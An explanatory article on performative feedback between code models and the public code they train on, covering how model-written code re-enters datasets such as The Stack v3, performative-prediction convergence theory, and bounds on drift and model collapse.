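# Performative feedback between code models and the public code they learn from

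## How code models learn from public code and write back into it

Code models are language models that write and edit computer programs. They get most of this ability from the public code corpus, the publicly readable code and programming text from which training sets come. Its main sources are GitHub, where developers store and share software projects, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Models now also add to this corpus. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which models write code, that code goes onto GitHub and then into the next training set, and the next model learns from the output of earlier ones.

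A prediction is performative when it changes the thing it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing it, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. The worry is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the idea, begins with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that a published forecast with enough authority alters economic activity and so invalidates itself. Similarly, when a navigation system names the fastest road, drivers may clog it. Other predictions come true because someone made them. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a bank predicts that a borrower will default, charges a higher interest rate for the risk, and thereby causes the default.

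A code model is also a predictor, since at each step it computes which piece of text is likely to come next. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) counts AI assistants among the predictors that people react to. A code model's predictions have a more direct effect than the bank's, which act through an interest rate, because the predicted text becomes part of the program when a developer accepts a suggestion.

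### The steps of the loop

The loop starts when developers publish code. A developer keeps a project in a repository, which is a folder of files and the history of their changes. Each saved change is called a commit. To change someone else's project on GitHub, a developer usually opens a pull request, a proposal that the maintainers can discuss, test, and then merge or refuse.

The largest open dataset of source code is *The Stack v3*, released in 2026 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. It contains code from 224 million GitHub repositories. To find them, Hugging Face combined a log of public GitHub activity with the records of Software Heritage, an archive of source code. Its crawler then downloaded the current state of each repository's main branch, without the history, and finished on 7 August 2025. If an assistant rewrites a human-written file, the next snapshot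 will therefore include only the new version, and the human version will remain only in older datasets.

To clean raw code, dataset builders usually identify the programming language, screen licences, and remove sensitive material and near-duplicates, according to *UltraData-Code* (2026). In The Stack v3, two files count as near-duplicates when their estimated overlap reaches 70 per cent, and the builders keep the copy from the repository with the most stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Removing near-duplicates reduced the collection from 113.7 to 99.3 terabytes. Further filters and size limits removed far more, leaving a training set of 15.9 terabytes, or about 4.9 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

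Most of the filtering rules are simple ones that drop files with too few letters, very long lines, or a marker of automatic generation in the first five lines. The marker rule works for build tools, which often add a marker to their output, but it usually misses functions that a developer has accepted from an assistant, because they usually have no marker. The Stack v3 has a flag for auto-generated files but none for files that a language model wrote.

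The Stack v3 contains only source code and notebooks, so models get programming answers from other sources. The Pile, an older open dataset that appears in the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), draws on GitHub and Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow.

A laboratory then trains a model on the collected text, normally in two phases. Pretraining, the long first phase, adjusts the model's parameters until the model predicts the next token well across the whole corpus. Fine-tuning is shorter and uses a smaller set of chosen material to shape how the model responds to requests. The training data end at a cutoff date, so the model has no later information unless someone supplies it in the request or through a search tool.

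Developers use the finished model through suggestions in their editor, through chat, or through a coding agent, a tool that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) cites GitHub's figure of more than 1.1 million public repositories that adopted AI coding tools between 2024 and 2025. Some of the output is published, and developers occasionally label it as AI-generated. The *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) searched Python and JavaScript files for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and kept 35,361 of them, from 12,962 repositories. These comments show that model output reaches the corpus, but they can't be used to measure how much, since GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 files per query and most developers have no reason to leave such a note. Human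 and model lines also alternate within the same file, so even an accurate label on the file would not show which lines the model wrote.

*Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article on a new dataset, concludes that a 2025 crawl of GitHub contains a substantial amount of code that models wrote or helped to write, and that future models will learn partly from this code.

The length of one turn varies a lot. The Stack's three versions have cutoffs in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and the latest came out about a year after its crawl. Commercial laboratories move faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, less than three months earlier. A turn can also begin with one company and end with another, since every laboratory can crawl whatever is public.

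### One function on its way round

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that begins with a short Python function, *fetch_weather*, which requests the temperature in a city from a web service. The function opens the web address with *urllib2*, a Python 2 module that does not exist in Python 3. A crawler collects the function, and none of the filters above removes it, because they check licences, letters, line lengths and overlaps but do not run the code.

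A model trains on this file and on many others like it. Later, a developer asks for a function that looks up a share price, and the model produces *fetch_stock*. The web address and field names are new, but the first line still imports *urllib2*, and the function makes its request through the same defunct call. He and colleagues use the pair to illustrate a pattern found in both training code and generated code. They also warn that the output depends not only on the training data but also on the model's design, the wording of the request and the way the software picks among likely tokens.

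If the developer runs the function under Python 3, it fails on the first line, so they swap in the modern module and commit a mix of the model's code and their own fix. But if they paste it into a public practice project and never run it, the next crawler downloads it. The file passes the same filters as the weather script, and both stay in the training set as long as they overlap by less than 70 per cent. The next model is then trained on the obsolete call twice, once in a file with a recent date.

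This second half is a thought experiment. No study has yet followed a real function from public code into a model and back. One reason, according to He and colleagues, is that laboratories seldom disclose where their training data came from, so outputs can't be reliably traced to their sources. Cause is also hard to establish. Fybish and Susnjak separate changes in data that a model causes from changes with outside causes, such as an ageing population in hospital records. The removal of *urllib2* from Python had nothing to do with code models, but if the call persists in new files, the cause may be a model, an old tutorial or habit.

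### Four routes from the model to the corpus

The model wrote the share-price function on GitHub, which is the most obvious way for its code to become public. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) ran a detector over commits to the top 1,000 GitHub repositories from 2022 to 2025 and found that AI-generated code made up a substantial fraction of new code. Models wrote a lot of the tests, documentation, refactoring and "glue code" that connects existing components, while people wrote most of the core logic and security-critical configuration. Nearly identical insecure templates also appeared in unrelated projects. The researchers suspect that these projects had the model in common, since they did not share maintainers.

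Models can also influence public code through developers' habits. Someone who reads model output all day may start to name variables and lay out functions the same way, even when typing code by hand. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) samples repositories by month of creation from January 2015 to September 2025, which allows a comparison of code from before and after assistants spread. A change in style over that period could come from imitation, from code that models wrote outright, or from both, and the dates alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

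Models also influence decisions that developers make before writing any code, such as which language and library to use. A developer who asks for a way to fetch share prices without naming a language may well get Python and a popular library, and then build the rest of the project around them. Each such project adds examples of the popular choice to the corpus. Hugging Face warns that widely used languages such as C, JavaScript and Python are already heavily overrepresented in The Stack v3.

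In the last route, code models reduce the number of answers posted publicly. Before assistants existed, a developer whose program failed on *import urllib2* might have asked about it on Stack Overflow, where other developers could later find the reply and crawlers could collect it. If the developer asks a model instead, the answer stays in a private conversation.

The model share, the fraction of newly added public code or text that models produced, measures only the first of these routes. Researchers can try to estimate it with a trained classifier, as in *Who is using AI to code?* (2025). But even a perfect classifier would correctly label code as human work when a person wrote it in a style imitated from a model or used a library that a model steered them toward. It would also have no text to classify when a question was never posted. Models can therefore have a large influence on the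 corpus even when the model share is low.

Theorists have begun to model this kind of influence. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), a generator's outputs shift users' preferences, the new preferences determine which outputs users keep, and the kept outputs train the next generator. The paper covers generative models in general, so whether its model fits programmers and their tools is an open question.

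### Synthetic data and private usage logs

Laboratories also deliberately train on synthetic data, which is text they have a model generate for that purpose. *Nemotron-Pretraining-Code*, a family of datasets that several other groups use, pairs real code from public repositories with material a model derived from it. The report *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) names five kinds of this derived material: reviews of the real code, questions and answers about it, rewritten versions, dialogues between a teacher and a student, and translations into other programming languages. The first phase of training for the report's foundation model included three passes over the real code and two over the synthetic code.

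This control separates synthetic data from unplanned feedback. The laboratory knows which text a model wrote and from what source, can test the code before training on it, and decides how much to use. In a GitHub crawl, it doesn't know which code a model wrote or from what source, and the amount depends on what millions of developers published. The distinction can become less clear once a laboratory releases its synthetic data. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) used its own crawl of GitHub code as well as both the real and synthetic parts of *Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v1*. The synthetic part was still labeled, but if someone copies a file from it into an ordinary repository, the file loses that label and becomes part of the public code.

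Usage logs are a separate source of training data. They record what developers typed, what the model suggested and what happened to the suggestion, and a company can train on them without making them public. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub announced in March that from 24 April it would train on interaction data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. The data include the suggestions that a user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor and file names. Business and enterprise customers are exempt. GitHub does not take the contents of private repositories "at rest", but it can train on code from a private repository that Copilot processes while the owner is working. The company had already trained on logs from Microsoft employees and reported that users then accepted more suggestions in several languages,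 though accepted code is not always correct.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists public datasets, crawled web pages, user data and synthetic data under separate headings. GitHub is among the platforms named for public datasets, and user data includes coding sessions from people who allow it. The form has no entry for model output that arrives inside the public data, so such code counts as public code.

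One accepted suggestion can take both the private and the public path. The log of the acceptance shows which words came from the model and which the developer changed. It may go to GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, though GitHub says it does not share these data with outside model providers. If the repository is public, every laboratory can access the commit, which contains the same function but does not show which words came from the model or what the developer changed.

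## Performative prediction and the conditions for stable retraining

If laboratories keep training on code that earlier models helped to write, the corpus could settle into a steady state or keep changing with every round. The theory of performative prediction addresses this question for predictors in general. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) founded the theory, and its central theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining settles. Code models break several of the theorem's assumptions, so it can be used to identify which quantities matter in the loop but not to forecast what will happen on GitHub.

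### The distribution map, stability and optimality

Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, whichever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replace this distribution with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data after someone deploys the model θ. For a code model, D(θ) would describe the code that developers publish while they work with that model.

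A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts an example z. For a code model, z is a piece of code, and the loss is high if the model gave low probability to the tokens in it. The performative risk is the average loss of a model on the data that it causes itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the data. Retraining ignores the second appearance. It takes the data that the current model θ(t) caused, treats them as fixed, and finds the best model for them:

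θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over examples z from D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

A biased coin illustrates the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so the forecast affects the outcome. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the stable model has θ = μ/(1−ε) = 0.125. When X is +1, it forecasts heads with a probability of 62.5 per cent, which matches the true probability that results. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1−2ε), or about 0.167. When X is +1, it forecasts 66.7 per cent and the true probability is 63.3 per cent, but its average squared error is still lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Similarly,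 a code model could lower its performative risk by making public code more uniform, so low performative risk is not evidence that the code is good.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking it only requires retraining a model on the data that results from its own deployment and seeing whether the model changes. Confirming that a model is optimal would require comparing it with every other possible model, each on its own data. For code models, that would mean knowing what GitHub would have looked like under models that nobody released.

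### When retraining converges

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three conditions. One concerns the world's response to the model, and the other two concern the loss.

The condition on the world is ε-sensitivity. It requires that the data move by at most ε times the distance between any two models:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest total of probability mass times distance moved needed to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is small, similar models lead to similar data.

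The loss must be jointly smooth with constant β. This means that when the example or the parameters change, the gradient, which is the direction and steepness of the loss's slope in the parameters, changes by at most β times as much. This limits how much a small shift in the data can change the model.

The loss must also be strongly convex with constant γ, meaning that it curves upward in every direction at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. Such a loss has a single lowest point, and its slope grows steadily with distance from that point.

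Under these conditions, retraining converges to one stable model from any starting point if εβ/γ is below 1. To see why, take two models that lie a distance r apart:

1. By sensitivity, the data they cause differ by at most εr.
2. By smoothness, the average gradients on these two sets of data differ by at most βεr at any given parameters.
3. The best model for a set of data lies where the average gradient is zero (or at the edge of the allowed range). With curvature of at least γ, a change of βεr in the gradient can move this point by at most βεr/γ.

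So after one round of retraining the two models are at most (εβ/γ)r apart. If εβ/γ is 0.5, every round at least halves the distance. Such a step is called a contraction, and repeating a contraction leads to a single fixed point by the Banach fixed-point theorem. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together.

Convergence slows as the factor εβ/γ approaches 1. The bound on the number of rounds is proportional to 1/(1 − εβ/γ), which is 2 when the factor is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.99.

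Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is not met. Their example without strong convexity uses the loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y always equals εθ. For a fixed y, this loss is a straight line in θ, so retraining moves θ to one end of the range. The outcome then changes sign, and the next round moves θ to the other end. Retraining alternates between θ = 1 and θ = −1 forever, however small ε is.

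### An example with one naming style

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. It follows a single feature of the corpus, the share c of new function names that use some naming style. People use the style at a rate of h = 0.40. Models write a share s of the new code, and their calibration error on this feature is b = 0.02, which means that they use the style two percentage points more often than the code they learned from. If each model trains only on the newest code, then

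c(t+1) = (1−s)h + s(c(t) + b)

The model here has one parameter, its estimate of how common the style is. With half the squared error as the loss, the best estimate is simply the average of the data, and both β and γ equal 1. If two models differ by one percentage point, the corpora that follow them differ by s points. The sensitivity ε is therefore equal to the model share s, and the condition εβ/γ < 1 becomes s < 1. The corpus settles where c(t+1) equals c(t), at

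c = h + sb/(1−s)

| Model share s | Rate at which the corpus settles | Rounds to cover 90 per cent of the way from 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.409 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.420 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.480 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.580 | 22 |

At s = 0.3, the loop barely changes the corpus. At s = 0.9, it turns a minority style into the majority style, even though human habits have not changed and each model is only two points off. The loop is stable in both cases, so stability doesn't mean the corpus stays close to what people would write. If models wrote all new code, nothing would pull the rate back, and it would rise by two points a round, reaching every name after thirty rounds.

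People's habits change too. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study data in which a fraction α comes from a source that the model does not affect. The rest responds to the model, so the contraction factor shrinks to (1−α)εβ/γ. In the naming example, α is the human share, 1−s, which again gives a factor of s. The outside source makes convergence easier, but the stable point moves whenever that source changes. If people's use of the style rose from 0.40 to 0.45, the stable point would also rise by 0.05. If their use stayed at 0.40 but the model share rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the stable point would move from 0.48 to 0.58.

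Lee and Zrnic saw both effects in a simulation of credit scoring. A larger outside part of the data brought the retrained models closer to the performance of the stable ones when that part stayed fixed, but moved them further from it when that part jumped at random every round. Human code therefore stabilizes the feedback loop best if human habits change slowly compared with the pace of retraining.

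The naming rule belongs to a family that Hardt analyses, in which each new model is a fixed signal plus a multiple of the previous model. For this family, three successive models are enough to measure the feedback. At s = 0.9 the naming rate goes from 0.400 to 0.418 to 0.4342, and the second change divided by the first is 0.9, which equals the model share. The method fails if the signal or the feedback changes between rounds. The three versions of The Stack would supply three values of c, but their cutoffs are unevenly spaced, and both human style and the model share could have changed between them.

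### Stable models with high risk, and loops that never settle

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the data. A stable model can still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the worst possible model.

In their example the data always equal εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Set β and γ to 1 and ε to 0.8, and let θ range from −10 to 10. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.8 each round, so a model that starts at 10 moves to 8, then to 6.4, and approaches 0, the only stable point. The performative risk is −0.3θ², where lower is better. It rises from −30 to −19.2, then to about −12.3, and approaches 0, its maximum. Each retrained model is the best one for the current data but does worse than its predecessor once the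 data change in response. The −βθz term lowers the loss most when θ and z are large and have the same sign. A larger θ would produce a larger z, but retraining treats z as fixed.

The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models is 16 here, which doesn't help because no allowed model is more than 10 away from the stable one. The problem appears once ε exceeds γ/(2β), half the limit for convergence. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their ideas confirmed without learning whether they hold up elsewhere.

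Other loops have no stable model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model forecasts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0 produces the outcome 1, so retraining moves the forecast to 1. That produces the outcome 0, so retraining moves the forecast back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. A comparable case in code would arise if maintainers banned a naming style whenever models used it in at least half of their output, and allowed it again whenever its share fell below half.

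The threshold violates the sensitivity condition because a tiny change in the forecast near one half flips the outcome. Thresholds are common in practice. Schools, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Coding assistants can have them too. An assistant that always picks the most likely token switches from one library to another when the second becomes more likely, so a small change in the weights can change every answer to the same request. This switch could also reinforce itself, as a later section on library choice describes.

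### Mixtures of models

One way to avoid these failures is to look for a mixture of models instead of a single model. Farina and Perdomo (2026) consider such mixtures in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. The provider draws one of several models at random for each use, and the mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture causes.

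Farina and Perdomo obtain such mixtures from online learning, where a learner picks a model in each round and then sees its loss. The learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret per round shrinks towards zero for any sequence of losses. They proved that an equal mixture of all the models such an algorithm has produced is stable to within Regret/T. This holds for any distribution map, even if the map has jumps or the model's influence is arbitrarily strong.

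The proof starts from the no-regret property, which means that, on the examples seen so far, no fixed model would have done much better than the sequence of models deployed. This property holds even if each loss depends on the model just chosen, as it does when data respond to the model. The examples are only samples from the distributions that the models caused, but the sampling errors average out to zero.

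In the threshold example, suppose each new model trains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest one. Starting from 0, the forecasts become 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half, the performatively optimal forecast. No single forecast is stable, but the mixture of these forecasts is very nearly stable, and in this case it is also close to optimal. Farina and Perdomo stress that in other problems stable solutions can have the highest performative risk.

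Finding a stable model can be much harder, even when one exists. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the task becomes PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a game is one example. The result holds even for a squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model. In the proof, they choose the loss so that retraining copies the data, which the current model θ determines through a function g(θ). A stable model is then any point where g(θ) = θ, and g can encode a hard fixed-point problem. They also proved that some instances require an exponential number of retraining rounds. These are worst-case results, and they don't imply that the loop between code models and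 GitHub is this hard.

A laboratory could try to bring εβ/γ below 1 by adding a penalty on large parameters, which raises γ. Hardt shows that a strong enough penalty makes retraining converge in his linear setting, however strong the positive feedback. But Anagnostides and colleagues warn that such a penalty may remove the meaningful solutions. In the naming example with s = 0.9, a penalty with a weight of 0.1 reduces the factor from 0.9 to about 0.82, but the corpus then settles at about 0.32, well below the human rate of 0.40. Hardt replies in part that anyone who knows the feedback strength can compute the original stable point from the penalised one. This correction relies on the linear rule, which nobody has tested on a code corpus.

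Finding a stable mixture can also take many deployments, since each round of the algorithm requires a new one. For a convex loss, ordinary gradient descent reduces the instability in proportion to 1/√T after T deployments, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, found a method that needs only about d·log(1/a) deployments to reduce the instability to a, where d is the number of parameters. When a is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. They also proved that if εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture their method finds gives a single stable model.

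For large neural networks, d is in the billions, so even this method would need far more releases than any laboratory will make. Farina and Perdomo note that a social media platform may deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. A laboratory that replaces each code model with its successor is also not using a mixture, so the stability result does not cover its current model.

### How well the theory fits code models

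Code models are neural networks, so their loss is not convex in the weights and isn't guaranteed to have the single lowest point that the contraction argument requires. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by describing a model through its predictions instead of its weights, since many common losses are convex in the predictions. This also suits code models because developers react to the text a model produces, not to its weights. It also allows comparisons between models of different sizes, for which a distance between weights has no clear meaning.

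In this version, retraining converges if √(Cε)·M/γ is below 1, where γ is the curvature of the loss in the predictions, M is the steepest slope of the loss, and C limits how much rarer a deployment can make any kind of input. This result requires that the network can also produce the average of any two of its prediction functions. Real networks of a fixed size usually don't meet this condition. For them, Mofakhami and colleagues proved a weaker result for squared error. If 2√(Cε)·M/γ is below 1, retraining ends up near a stable predictor, at a distance that depends on how well the network can approximate the best predictions.

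This result requires a stricter measure of sensitivity, which uses the χ² divergence instead of the earth mover's distance. The χ² divergence is finite only if both distributions contain the same kinds of examples, so a deployment may make some code more or less common but can't introduce a kind of file that never appears under another model. The public code corpus could easily violate this condition. But the stricter measure is necessary, because Mofakhami and colleagues constructed a loop that oscillates forever at any sensitivity measured with the earth mover's distance.

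Code models also differ from the paper's examples. They train on log loss, whose curvature in the model's raw scores shrinks as the model grows more confident, so the required γ exists only if something limits that confidence. The experiments used a credit-scoring network with six hidden units and eleven input features. Retraining converged in the settings where the theorem predicts it, but this provides little evidence about language models.

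Hardt's analysis is closer to language modelling because it works directly with the probability of the next token in each context. It assumes that training reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly. In the naming example, this would mean b = 0, and the corpus would settle at the human rate for any s below 1. Real training leaves some error, and the example shows how the feedback loop can multiply it.

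Another difference is that several firms deploy code models at once, and all of them can train on the same public code. For this case, Farina and Perdomo cite a convergence condition from Narang and colleagues, which requires the squares of the firms' factors εβ/γ to add up to less than 1. Three firms with a factor of 0.5 each would meet the condition with a sum of 0.75, but adding a fourth would raise the sum to 1 and violate it.

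In the naming example, whether the corpus converges depends only on the models' total share of new code, but where it settles also depends on whether the firms' models err in the same direction. Shared errors are therefore more worrying than a large number of firms. If two firms each write 45 per cent of new code and both overuse the style by two percentage points, the corpus settles at 0.58, as it would with a single firm writing 90 per cent. If one overuses it and the other underuses it by the same amount, the errors cancel and the corpus stays at 0.40.

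The no-regret result also extends to several firms without any condition on their combined influence. But the stable object is then a mixture over the firms' joint histories, so to use it, all the firms would have to serve their models from the same randomly drawn past date.

Farina and Perdomo call the assumption that models have only a weak and smooth influence "patently false in practice", based on evidence from medicine, education and online search. Nobody has measured this influence for code, so there is no estimate of ε for GitHub. Estimating ε means comparing the data that two different models would cause, but GitHub has only one history. The basic theory also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, but GitHub keeps old code. The next section covers the effect of that code.

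An experiment could measure part of how public code changes in response to a model. Lee and Zrnic describe methods that deploy two slightly different models, for example to two halves of a population, and compare the results. The provider of a coding assistant could split its users this way and compare the code that each half publishes. The comparison would miss some of the effect, because developers in one half read and copy code from the other.

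## What accumulation and the human share of new data do to the loop

Old code stays on GitHub as new code arrives, so a training set collected in 2026 contains code from every generation of code models so far, as well as code people wrote before assistants existed. This build-up slows the loop because one year's output is only a small part of the whole. The corpus's long-run makeup depends on other things, mainly how much new code people keep writing and how closely each model's output matches the code it learned from.

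### Data that depend on their own past

To let the data depend on earlier data, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map D(θ) with a transition map:

d(t) = Tr(d(t−1); θ(t))

In stateful performative prediction, the new distribution d(t) depends on the current model θ(t) and the previous distribution d(t−1). An equilibrium is a distribution and a model such that deploying the model leaves the distribution unchanged and retraining on the distribution leaves the model unchanged.

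For convergence, Brown and colleagues require that the new distribution move by at most ε times the sum of the changes in the old distribution and the model. Retraining then converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where β and γ are the smoothness and curvature of the loss, as before. Since β is never smaller than γ, this condition can hold only if ε is below one half. When the new distribution doesn't depend on the old one, the condition is εβ/γ < 1, which can allow values of ε up to 1.

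A small example shows why the stricter condition is needed. The data are a single number d, the next number is 1 + εd + εθ, and the loss is squared error, so retraining sets θ equal to d. Each change in the model then enters the data twice, once directly and once through the old data, so each step is 2ε times as long as the one before. At ε = 0.6, retraining would converge without the εd term, but with it the steps grow by a factor of 1.2.

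A code corpus behaves better than this example because it averages old and new code. In another case from the same paper, the next distribution is (1−w)d + wD(θ), where d is the old distribution, D(θ) is the distribution of new data under model θ, and w is the weight of the new data. If a corpus grows by a quarter each round, w is 0.2. The general theorem does not cover this case because the old distribution alone has a weight of 0.8. But with squared error and a D whose mean moves by 0.6 times any change in the model, the distance to the equilibrium is multiplied by 0.92 each round. It would be multiplied by 0.6 if all the old data disappeared, so accumulation slows this loop but does not make it unstable.

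Developers also adopt new models at different times. Brown and colleagues represent this with k groups, where the first reacts to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. They prove that retraining still converges under the older condition εβ/γ < 1.

Farina and Perdomo dropped the conditions on the data, so their no-regret result holds even if each distribution depends in any way on the whole history of models. For a strongly convex loss, it covers training on all data gathered so far. But the result concerns only the average over many rounds, so the data may never settle.

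### The δ/(1−s) bound

These results concern convergence, but not how far the corpus moves from what people would have written. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, gave a bound on this distance for a simple model of the web:

1. A laboratory trains the first model on human examples.
2. In each later round, people add m new examples from the original human distribution. The latest model adds k more by answering new inputs.
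3. All of these examples join the pool, and nothing leaves it.
4. The laboratory trains the next model from scratch on the whole pool.

They track one measured feature, which they call a bias. For code, it could be the share of function names in some style. The calibration error δ is the largest expected gap between this feature in a model's output and in its training data. Under the bound, the feature in the output stays within δ(m+k)/m of its value in the original human data, however many rounds pass. The model share s is k/(m+k), so the bound equals δ/(1−s).

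The errors don't grow without limit because human examples keep moving the pool back toward the human data. Suppose the pool is a distance x from the human data. The model's output is then up to x + δ away, and the average new example is up to s(x + δ) away. When x reaches sδ/(1−s), the average new example is no further from the human data than the pool is, so adding more examples doesn't move the pool further away. The model's output is then up to δ/(1−s) from the human data.

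The naming example in the previous section led to the same end point, although each model there trained only on the newest code. So if δ is constant, keeping old code changes how long the drift takes but not where it ends. The remaining distance shrinks in proportion to the size of the corpus raised to the power −(1−s), the same rate that Hardt derived for models that learn without error. For the drift to cover 90 per cent of the distance, the corpus must grow a hundredfold at s = 0.5 and ten-billion-fold at s = 0.9.

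The table gives the distance between model output and human data as a multiple of δ. The last column applies the same rule to a corpus that starts out entirely human and grows tenfold in small steps.

| Model share s | Long-run limit, 1/(1−s) | After tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.68 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.85 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.25 |

With a calibration error δ of two percentage points and s = 0.9, model output would eventually be 20 points off, but only 5.7 points off by the time the public code had grown tenfold. Even if people stopped adding code, the error at that point would be only 3.3 times δ. Over such a period, halving δ would reduce the error more than lowering s from 0.99 to 0.9.

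### Sampling and top answers

The size of δ depends partly on how software turns a model's probabilities into output. Taori and Hashimoto illustrate this with photographs of health workers who could be either doctors or nurses, in a dataset with twice as many nurses. A classifier that always gives the most likely label calls them all nurses, which is the best guess for each picture but raises the share labeled nurse from two thirds to one. A model that samples its labels in proportion to their probabilities keeps that share at two thirds.

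The same applies to any choice in code that the request leaves open. If 60 per cent of files use double quotation marks for strings and 40 per cent use single ones, an assistant that always picks the most likely option will write only double marks, so δ is 40 points. If models like this write half of all new files, the share of double marks in the corpus will approach 80 per cent, whereas it would stay at 60 per cent if they sampled instead.

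If a model's probability for every possible event is within δ of that event's probability in the data, sampling also guarantees that the share of output with any given feature is within δ of its share in the data. Always choosing the model's most likely answer gives no such guarantee, because a feature with a small majority in the data can then appear in all of the output.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound in three experiments with models that were small by 2022 standards. The first used image classifiers on a dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs. The dataset grew from 50,000 examples to 500,000, with 5,000 added per round. The share of pictures that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when models supplied 80 per cent of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when they supplied half. Both increases were well within the bound. Accuracy also improved, by 1.6 and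 2.4 points respectively, so a laboratory that tracked only accuracy would have missed the drift. The classifiers output only their top label, but they behaved like samplers because they had fitted their training data almost perfectly.

The second experiment began with a large calibration error. The models labelled people in pictures of activities such as cooking, where 70 per cent of the people in the dataset were women, but the first model predicted women in 90 per cent of cases. After 16 rounds, that figure rose to 97 per cent when models supplied 80 per cent of the labels, and to 95 per cent when they supplied half. The bound was useless because it exceeded 100 per cent. In categories with mostly men, the predictions shifted towards men.

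In the third experiment, the closest to code models, an early language model called GPT-2 small completed sentences, and its output made up 80 per cent of the new text. One version used nucleus sampling, which draws from the most likely tokens that together hold 90 per cent of the probability. The other used beam search, which looks for the most likely whole continuation. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a rough measure of repetition, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

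The beam-search result exceeded the bound. The bound requires a δ that holds for every dataset in the loop, but the experimenters could only estimate δ from the first model, and beam search may not stay as well calibrated on later data. Training the model five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data, reduced the final count to 0.8. This tested the explanation, but it is not a practical remedy because it also made the model much worse at predicting new text.

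### The dispute over model collapse

The bound covers a systematic error in one feature. Research on model collapse has mostly studied random errors, which arise because each model trains on a finite sample. In the best-known result, from Shumailov and colleagues, each model trains only on the previous model's output, a scheme called replacement, and rare material disappears first.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, analyzed replacement, where each round trains only on the previous round's output, for a simple language model that estimates next-token probabilities by counting. A token that doesn't appear in one round's sample gets a probability of zero and never returns. Eventually only one token remains in each context, which they call total collapse. The chance that a given token is the one that remains equals its original probability.

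For example, if the two quotation styles start at 60 and 40 per cent and each round has 100 samples, total collapse takes between 96 and 4,753 rounds on average by their formula. Their simulations suggest that the true time is near the lower end. The minority style would win in four cases out of ten. Larger samples delay the collapse but can't prevent it. By contrast, under Hardt's assumption of exact learning, a model that trains only on its own output never changes.

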